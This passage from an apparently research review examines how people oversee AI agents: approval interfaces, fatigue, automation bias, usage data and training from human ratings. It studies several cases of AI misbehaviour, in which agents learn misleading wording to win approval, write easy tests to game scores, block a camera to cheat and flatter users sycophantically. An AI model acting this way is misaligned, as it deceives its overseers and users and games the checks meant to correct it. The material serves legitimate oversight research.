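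This software works from events that have already happened. In the invoice example, the damage occurs as soon as the agent sends the file, and the record contains everything a reviewer needs to foresee it. Step 6 of the storage plan is harder because somebody has to predict that auditors will ask for the missing logs in month 8. An interface could also show that prediction above the buttons, but a reviewer couldn't check it against a record of past events, as the invoice reviewer could.

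### Deciding action by action or in advance

A person who approves a plan decides earlier than one who approves each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared early and late decisions, although the groups also differed in other ways. In the study, 113 people in the United States without professional software backgrounds each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

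One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the 10 actions that an AI model passed to them, including all seven unnecessary ones. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

Writing rules in advance seemed to make people less safe. People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on every action. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points, with an interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then approved 133 of the 199 unnecessary actions that were returned to them for a decision.

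Construal level theory does not readily explain this result. Although the third group made some of its decisions before the day began, "allow" rules accounted for only 15 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went through. People approved the rest when the agent asked, at which point the action was no more distant than it was for the other groups. The groups also saw different numbers of requests, and each rule covered many possible actions. Yan therefore treats the experiment as a comparison of three complete systems, which cannot isolate the effect of deciding early.

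The experiment also doesn't explain why people in the third group approved so much at the moment of decision. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Assignment wasn't fully random either, because a later round of recruitment added people only to this group. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor guide to how much harm they are stopping.

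### Editing a plan before it runs

In the largest experiment on the question, letting reviewers edit a plan, rather than only accept or reject it, often did not improve the results. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. For each task, an agent running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, wrote a plan and carried it out in a simulation. About half of the participants could edit the plans beforehand. About half of those who could edit, and about half of those who could not, checked each action while the agent was working.

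The agent's plans for three of the six tasks were already perfect, and editing made them worse on average. On a five-point scale, the quality of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group of editors and 4.8 in the other. Editing helped with the currency plan, in which the agent had put two transactions into one step and would carry out only one of them. The unedited plan never produced the right result, while people who could edit it got the right result only 10% to 13% of the time.

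Across all six tasks, the agent produced the right result 54% of the time on its own, 47% when people only edited the plan, and 56% when people both edited the plan and checked each action. These differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers had chosen a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit or harm.

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Among those who could not edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, although it always failed. The study's overall measure of trust is harder to interpret because it counts trust in any plan with less than a perfect score as a mistake. The credit card plan was one of these, but it led to the right result 78% of the time without human help, so people had fairly good reason to trust it.

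More advanced editing tools may make little difference to how well people repair plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at a research laboratory to repair plans that could contain errors. Each person used both a basic set of editing tools and a larger set that could also merge, split or rewrite selected steps. Plans repaired with the basic set were slightly better, but 13 people are too few to show which set is better.

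Easier explanations also did not clearly improve people's plans in a larger experiment. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon. The 19 possible goals had different point values and could not all fit in the time available. One group could ask an AI system about conflicts between goals in ordinary language, while the other chose from a fixed list of questions and received standard answers. The groups averaged 20.8 and 20.5 points out of 27, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the first group rated its explanations as more helpful.

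### Faster checking and false confidence

An interface that people find helpful can also make them more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how people check an agent's work on the web. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In one task in the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent guessed a child's ticket price it could not find. This happened to six people, and only three noticed.

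The second study compared different summaries of work the agent had already finished. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the two summaries were used for different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Someone reading the 18-step storage plan could easily make the same mistake, because each step is a sensible way to save money.

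For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list and linked each item to the evidence for it. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer averaged 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. Accuracy barely changed, with 37 of 48 judgments correct with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The effect size was *g* = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

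The new display put a green check mark next to a requirement whenever the agent had recorded meeting it, even if the record was wrong. This may have caused some of the false confidence. The consequence view in Hossain and colleagues' experiment used a separate record of what the agent had actually done, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with that view than with the log. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the source of the record made the difference.

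The setting closest to the storage plan is software developers approving whole plans. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked 16 people with software experience to plan two new features for a bookmark manager. Each person planned one feature in a coding agent's ordinary planning mode and the other in Waypoint, an interface that marks the plan's assumptions and decisions. Waypoint also lets the reviewer comment on any part of the plan and add tests that the finished work must pass.

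People spent an average of 18.0 minutes on review and revision with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent took to revise its plan. They also asked for more substantial changes with Waypoint. They made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6 without it, and corrected or added required behavior 15 times, compared with 7. Afterwards they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan (3.9 compared with 3.4 on a five-point scale), but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the software and the plan.

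The experiment cannot show whether this extra willingness was justified. The researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans, and every finished program passed the tests, as did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. To find out whether Waypoint helps people stop bad plans, researchers would need to include some plans that fail.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 30 people judged plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. Half of the AI-written plans were wrong. People judged 76% of these plans correctly without explanations and 88% with them, but explanations did not increase their trust in the planner. People still misjudged about one plan in eight with explanations, even though each explanation stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Because people read this before giving their verdict,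 the result doesn't show that explanations help people find errors themselves.

When people could ask the AI to rewrite part of a plan, they judged 69% of the plans correctly, which was not significantly different from 76%. Their trust rose slightly after the rewrite, but not significantly.

### Missing information, poor attention and distance

A reviewer might wrongly approve step 6 for at least three reasons. The plan may not mention the audit, the reviewer may skim past the line that mentions it, or the reviewer may understand the line but give too little weight to a loss in month 8. The date of the audit would explain the mistake only in the third case.

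The experiments give the best evidence for missing information as a cause of unsafe approvals. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the plain prompt with the full log, unsafe approvals fell by 27 out of 120, even though the harms were no closer in time. Outside the laboratory, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. In 80 cases, the agent had automatic approval, so a better prompt would have made no difference.

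Poor attention probably caused many of the remaining mistakes. Reviewers with the consequence view still approved 24% of the rule-breaking requests, although the restriction and the consequence were on the same screen. Some may not have read both, some may have misunderstood them, and others may have decided that the violation was too minor to matter. He, Kim and colleagues saw attention decline within a single session, as people who had checked intermediate results carefully at the start began to accept plausible ones. Practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe watching agents less closely as they grow more confident in them.

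Delay cannot explain these mistakes, because the harm in the experiments either followed immediately or had already happened. Other kinds of psychological distance may have contributed. The scenarios were mostly imaginary and the data belonged to strangers, so in the theory's terms the harm was hypothetical and socially distant. But this was equally true of all four interfaces that Hossain and colleagues compared, so it does not explain the differences between them.

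The workflows varied in length, but not in how soon harm followed approval. A 12-step workflow only had a longer history before the request. Reviewers approved 33% of the rule-breaking requests in 12-step workflows when using the log and 22% when using the consequence view, close to the overall rates of 32.5% and 24%. With only 60 such requests per interface, this is weak evidence that a long history makes little difference.

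Questions asked immediately after the verdict could help distinguish the three causes:

| Cause of the wrong approval | What the reviewer remembers about step 6 | What should reduce approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Nothing about the audit, because the plan omits it | Adding the audit to the plan |
| Poor attention | Nothing about the audit, although the plan mentions it | Making the line easier to notice |
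| Distance or delay discounting | The date, the 20% chance and the $400,000 | Moving the audit closer |

Memory is an imperfect guide to a reviewer's reasoning, since a reviewer may take in a number and forget it a minute later, or remember everything and still have multiplied wrongly. The strongest evidence for an effect of distance would be that people who remember the same facts but read different dates reach different verdicts.

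### The missing experiment

An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same storage plan and changing only the audit date, which would be the end of month 8 for one group and the end of month 20 for the other. Both groups would see the same sums in step 6, already converted to today's money. The expected loss would exceed the savings by $8,000, so both groups should reject the step. If random assignment has made the groups alike, a reliable difference in their approvals must come from the date.

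A similar comparison could test how the spread of a harm affects reviewers' decisions. One group would read that step 14 makes 50,000 users lose 20 seconds a week each, and the other that it makes 500 users lose 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) a week each. The total is about 278 hours a week in both versions. A reviewer may reasonably think that one person losing half an hour is worse than 100 people losing 20 seconds each, so the instructions should tell reviewers to value every lost hour at $30. Both groups should then reject the step, because it saves only $2,000 a week and the lost time is worth about $8,300.

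The existing studies suggest some additions to the experiment. A third version of the plan could leave out the audit to show how much missing information matters compared with the date. Some plans should be safe, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Participants should rate how willing they are to approve each step as well as give a verdict, since a rating can reveal a change too small to turn a rejection into an approval.

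The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For two equal groups and a rating scale, the standard formula is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

*n* is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The table gives combined totals for both groups. A simple verdict requires more people than a rating because reluctant and enthusiastic approvals count the same.

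| True effect, *d* | Equivalent change in approvals | People needed with a rating | People needed with only a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% to 69% | About 130 | About 200 |
| 0.2 | 50% to 58% | About 790 | About 1,230 |
| 0.08 | 50% to 53% | About 4,900 | About 7,700 |

The last row uses the effect of time on abstraction from Calderon and colleagues' multilab study. If time affected verdicts only through abstraction, its effect on them would be smaller still. If that effect were 0.04, as in the earlier calculation, the experiment would need almost 20,000 people. Delay discounting could produce a larger effect. A realistic first experiment would therefore test only whether the date affects verdicts, and later experiments could test why.

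Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person review several different plans, all with near dates or all with distant ones. If each person reviews *k* plans, and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's ratings of different plans, the number of people needed shrinks to this fraction of the original:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*) / *k*

If each person reviews six plans, and one person's responses to different plans have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs one third as many people as it would with one plan each. About 260 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2, and about 1,600 to detect an effect of 0.08. Tired reviewers may stop reading the dates, so researchers would need to vary the order of the plans and check whether the effect fades during the session.

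With 790 people giving one rating each, the 95% interval would extend about 0.14 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of exactly zero would therefore rule out the medium-sized effects reported in the older literature, but not an effect of 0.08. A company that reviews a few plans a year could safely ignore an effect that small, but one that decides on 1,000 steps like step 6 every year might approve about 32 more of them when the audit is far away. At an average loss of $8,000 each, those approvals would cost it about $250,000 a year.

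## How people oversee agents in everyday work

In most of the experiments, reviewing was the participants' main task. At work, people often have other things to do, and they also have to decide how much time an agent's plan deserves. Interviews, fieldwork and usage records give some idea of how they decide, and so of when they might pay too little attention to a late or widespread harm.

### Deciding what to check

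In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, for about half an hour each and asked them to recall times they had accepted an AI's output without checking it carefully.

People said they checked more when the stakes seemed high, and less when they were short of time, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. One person would not use an AI's output directly for high-priority work. Another checked the AI's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

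This is a sensible way to save effort, but it requires people to judge the stakes before checking, when they know least about the plan. A reviewer who assumes step 6 of the storage plan is routine housekeeping may never look closely enough to find out about the audit.

Some people knew they were skipping checks, and one attributed this to a lack of discipline rather than of awareness. Another said they might not notice when they were very busy. Several recognized a lapse only after something visibly went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist. In step 6, the equivalent warning would be a failed audit in month 8, after the reviewer might have approved many similar steps.

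The interviews probably understate how often lapses go unnoticed, since nobody can recall one they never discovered.

### Missing a fault with confidence

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 people who knew basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden fault. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

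People fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did at least one check beyond the required ones, but in 23 attempts they checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total. Testing a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, was an obvious way to expose this, but people had to think of that test themselves. In five attempts, people produced evidence of the fault but did not recognize it.

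A reviewer could check step 6 in the same general way, confirming that the new retention setting works and the bill falls, and feel confident without asking who might need the old records.

Seeing an agent fail may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the evidence is weak.

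Some professional developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers who used coding agents. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so other workplaces may differ. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result, so approving a plan was not their only chance to catch a mistake. But watching the agent and reviewing its finished work would do little to reveal the loss in step 6, which comes months later.

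### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Passi also studied oversight in a setting where people were looking for errors. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report for the research organization Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on routine research tasks. The report divides oversight into steering before the work, monitoring during it and auditing afterward.

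In the auditing example, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

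Such an audit can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

The lead researcher, Ryo, monitored the work with a graph of a fly's left and right leg movements. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should alternate too. This quick check can reveal gross errors but miss small ones. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, from one. An agent that overlooks the difference when it moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look plausible.

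Steering the agent meant deciding how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps and other guidance. In one small test, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The scientists also worried that a detailed prompt would give away the solution they wanted the agent to find. Giving away the solution wouldn't matter outside a test, but writing a detailed prompt takes time and requires the user to foresee what could go wrong. A manager who thought to warn the agent about audits would probably have caught the problem in step 6 anyway.

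These scientists were evaluating agents, so they probably looked harder for mistakes than most users do. But their methods depended on knowing what a correct analysis looks like, and nobody reviewing the storage plan could compare the month 8 audit with a known answer.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Usage records cover far more people, but in much less detail. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

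People therefore seem to examine plans more critically than individual actions. But the gap may overstate the difference in care, because most single actions are probably safe and a user may reject a plan just because the agent misunderstood the request. Neither figure measures how many harmful proposals people stopped.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction set off about 10 agent actions. This division of labor could be risky for step 6, because the exact number of days to keep logs may look like a technical detail for the agent to settle, even though the company's chance of passing the audit depends on it.

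People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

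Anthropic suggests that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Across all experience levels, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users can see most of these problems while the agent is working. The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, so the figures provide little evidence about reviewing work that takes days.

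Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a Stanford laboratory studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. In over half of them, people delegated tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. Most users kept some control, and they set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations. The sample excluded business accounts, so it may not represent people who review plans for an employer.

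### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that users had turned off permission checks from the start in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was promoting that check, so it had an interest in the comparison.

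Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably contributed to this fall, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue cannot fully explain the approvals, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session. The stakes may have seemed low because testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. The rarity of dangerous commands may also have mattered. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half the requests broke the rules, reviewers with the plain prompt rejected 45% of the bad ones.

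Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this bias and fatigue are parts of a larger problem. Agents produce more material than people can follow and repeatedly ask for approval. People respond by approving quickly, and they also lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge. If developers then train agents to win approval, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. The evidence for these claims varies:

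| Claim | Main evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| Reviewers trust plans and passing tests too readily | Interviews with agent users by Dhanorkar and colleagues |
| Frequent requests cause approval fatigue | Accounts from developers and users of agents |
| People accept wrong suggestions | Research on older automation and on AI advice |
| People who hand over work lose skill and awareness | Research on automation since the 1980s, and on other uses of AI |
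| Training on careless approvals encourages more of them | A hypothesis, supported by related findings on chatbots |

The central claim is that overseeing agents wears down people's ability to oversee them. It rests mainly on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they must take over. The argument is plausible for agents, but testing it directly would require following the same reviewers for months. Passi also co-wrote the developer interviews and the laboratory report, so the agreement among the three works is not independent confirmation.

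Fatigue and automation bias could each lead a reviewer to approve step 6, whether the audit was next week or in month 8. If fatigue is the cause, mistakes should increase with the number of earlier requests, and if it is automation bias, people should approve the step more often with an agent's recommendation than without one.

### Does a distant harm get less scrutiny?

If people check more carefully when the stakes seem high, and distant harms seem less serious, they may check for distant harms less carefully. How much this matters depends on the size of the harm. Suppose half an hour of checking costs $50 and has a 1% chance of preventing a loss. The check is worth doing if the loss would exceed $5,000. A reviewer who judged distant losses to be half their true size would wrongly skip the check for losses between $5,000 and $10,000, but would still investigate a possible loss of $400,000.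 The greater danger in step 6 is that the reviewer never thinks of the audit, and so sees nothing at stake.

Distance may also make people review more carefully. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who lets Claude Code run without manual approval for all his own coding, but returns to manual review for work that touches other teams. Those teams are more socially distant from him, yet he checks that work more closely. He may be thinking of his responsibility to them or of the complaints he would receive. One anecdote in a company's promotional article is not enough to establish whether distance has this effect.

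Existing usage records contain what people clicked but not how far away a consequence seemed to them. Asking an AI to infer that perceived distance from old conversations would be unreliable. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when researchers ask Claude to judge every conversation, it gives an answer even when the conversation contains little evidence.

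To test the link, a company would need to record several things about each step that a reviewer considers:

- the date, likelihood and size of each expected consequence, and who would bear it;
- how distant and how serious the consequence seemed to the reviewer, and what they thought the step was for;
- how long they spent on the step and which evidence they opened;
- how many requests they had already handled, how much time they had, and how reliable the agent had recently been;
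- the verdict, and what eventually happened.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who fixed a hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not. They also went longer without typing and rated their own checking as more thorough. The results suggest that these three measures are worth recording as signs of scrutiny. Confidence, heart rate and breathing did not reliably differ between the two groups.

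Asking reviewers about a consequence may make them think harder about it, so the company should ask only a random selection of them and compare their verdicts with everyone else's. It would also need to vary the dates, as in the proposed experiment with two audit dates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A company could plant the same bad step in many plans, choose at random whether the loss comes in month 1 or month 8, and make sure that no agent carries out the step. If the later date made the loss seem more distant without changing how serious it seemed or how long people spent checking, reduced scrutiny would not explain any difference in approvals.

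Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use to evaluate staff. Reviewers who expected this might leave a plan open to look careful, which would make the reading times useless.

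## Ratings given before and after the outcome is known

A reviewer who wrongly approves step 6 of the storage plan costs one company an expected $8,000. The mistake can do far more damage if a developer trains the agent on reviewers' verdicts, because the agent may then propose similar steps to all its users. If 1,000 companies approved the step, their combined expected loss would be $8 million. Mitchell and colleagues raise this possibility for agents, but the evidence so far comes from chatbots, which developers have trained on people's ratings for years.

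The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score higher. Developers now use other training signals too, but human feedback is still central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). People usually give this feedback right after reading an answer, before they can know its outcome.

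### How an error becomes a target

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to value an AI's output. Its foresight value is what a person expects it to be worth, given what they believe after reading it. Its hindsight value is its expected worth according to a model of the world that the output has not influenced. The difference matters because the AI can influence the foresight value through its choice of words.

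Step 6 saves $72,000 before an audit that may cost $400,000. Let *p* be the true chance of the loss and *q* the chance that the rater has in mind:

*value as the rater sees it* = $72,000 − *q* × $400,000

*actual expected value* = $72,000 − *p* × $400,000

*gap* = (*p* − *q*) × $400,000

The true chance is 20%. If vague wording leads the rater to assume 5%, the step seems to be worth $52,000 when it is really worth −$8,000, a gap of $60,000. Now suppose that during training the agent tries four versions of the step (the figures are again invented):

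| Version | Value as the rater sees it | Actual expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the logs alone | $0 | $0 |
| Shorten retention, and state the 20% chance of a loss | −$8,000 | −$8,000 |
| Shorten retention, and say that auditors "may have questions" | $52,000 | −$8,000 |
| Shorten retention only for logs that auditors never request | $32,000 | $32,000 |

The last version is best for the company, but the vague one gets the highest rating, so training makes the agent more likely to write the vague one. The agent can learn this without intending to mislead anyone, just by trying the vague wording a few times and scoring well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people or training methods aim at it.

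Some errors would do little harm. If the rater overvalued all four versions by $60,000, their order would stay the same, and random errors would mostly cancel out over many ratings. Errors are dangerous when they favor one kind of plan over another. Delay discounting can produce such an error even when the plan is honest. The hyperbolic discounter from the earlier calculation values step 6 at about $2,200, so this rater's scores would train the agent to prefer step 6 to leaving the logs alone.

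Abstract thinking about distant events could also produce such an error, though nobody has shown that it does. The research on ratings before and after an outcome shows that people make errors of foresight in general, but not that construal level causes them.

### Showing raters the outcome first

Liang and colleagues tested a remedy called hindsight simulation. An AI model simulates what happens after someone follows a chatbot's advice, and the rater sees the result before giving a rating. The chatbot then gains much less by overstating how well things will turn out.

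Liang and colleagues trained small open models to advise simulated customers on products, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping task, each customer had one firm requirement, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and chose among three products whose features only the model could see. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a suitable TV bought for $1,860 when the cheapest one cost $1,438 scored about 0.77. The researchers call this score the true utility.

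Another AI model played the customers and gave the ratings. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. It often claimed that products had features they lacked. When raters learned whether the purchase met the requirement before giving their ratings, the chatbot's average rating was 0.41 and its true utility was 0.18. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when a much smaller and less accurate model ran the simulation.

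Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, one trained with immediate ratings and the other with hindsight simulation. The participants rated the chatbot, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, which gave a measure of regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight simulation |
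|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer with only those ratings could not have told which one gave better advice.

Psychological distance probably did not cause these mistakes. People learned the outcome within minutes, and they chose badly because the chatbot gave them false or incomplete information.

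Hindsight simulation would be harder to apply to step 6. A simulation that stopped after six months would show $54,000 in savings and no audit, making the step look better than it is. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks as the simulation covers more time, but someone still has to know that it should include month 8. They also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in long, complicated processes.

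Luck can also mislead raters who see how a plan turned out. In four out of five accurate simulations of step 6, the company passes the audit and keeps its $72,000. In the fifth, it loses $328,000 overall. A rater who saw one simulation and picked the plan that turned out better would prefer step 6 to doing nothing 80% of the time, although the step loses $8,000 on average. To avoid this, raters would need to see many simulated outcomes together, or give ratings that reflected the size of each gain or loss.

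Raters may also need to see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one failure Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a suitable model at $950 and left out another at $770. The dishwasher the customer bought had adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome did not reveal the omission. Similarly, a reviewer who learned that step 6 went well would not discover that a safer version was available.

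*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a later method for training agents that uses hindsight without human raters. A "hindsight teacher" model reassesses each action after seeing the feedback that followed it, and the agent learns from that reassessment. This suits actions with quick results, but the immediate feedback for step 6 would probably be a message confirming the new retention period, which would contain no information about the audit.

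### Training on forecasts instead of outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes creates a different risk, because the agent may learn to manipulate them. An agent rewarded for passing the audit could learn to forge the missing logs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which removes the incentive for plans like this, in which an early step sets up a later reward that the agent should not get.

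Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA reward an agent's step differently:

*ordinary training*: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

*MONA*: reward for this step + an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

Under MONA, training does not credit a step with the later rewards it makes possible. The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only by taking steps the overseer expects to be useful. For example, forging logs would earn a reward only if the overseer approved of it.

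In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write ten tests for a program and then write the program. A second model scored the tests for correctness but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor programs that passed them. Its training score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the training score was lower and the programs were better, although both methods used the same feedback. The model no longer gained from writing easy tests, because the reward for the program did not count towards the reward for writing the tests.

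Under MONA, an agent can still mislead the overseer about a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well, and that their method cannot fix flattery. If the overseer thinks the vague version of step 6 is worth $52,000, MONA will train the agent to propose it. A failed audit would not correct the training, because MONA deliberately excludes the agent's real outcomes from the approval.

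Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the overseer's forecasts in a simple computer game, and the agent could still learn the intended behavior if it was allowed to look a few steps ahead. But random noise does not imitate the error of a reviewer who consistently gives late losses too little weight. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could get better forecasts from research teams or prediction markets. A company could also study audits from before it used agents, since agents cannot have influenced them.

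The main follow-up uses the same game. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by blocking a camera with another box. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to no cheating and to the intended behavior in 99.9%. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with models that had learned to predict whether a move would lead to intended behavior or cheating. With the best of these models, the agent never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the agent may have had too little practice. We won't know how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer until someone runs longer tests.

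Hindsight simulation and MONA therefore conflict. Farquhar and colleagues criticize hindsight feedback using an experiment in which a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding on the loan. They built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer. When they based approval of the rewritten application on the decision it led to, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. Hindsight would help more in step 6, where the danger is that the reviewer overlooks the audit, but MONA would help more if the agent could tamper with the audit. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the likely loss in performance.

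### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

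Before release, OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a poor safeguard against this problem because it relied on much the same information as the new reward, which was what people liked at the time.

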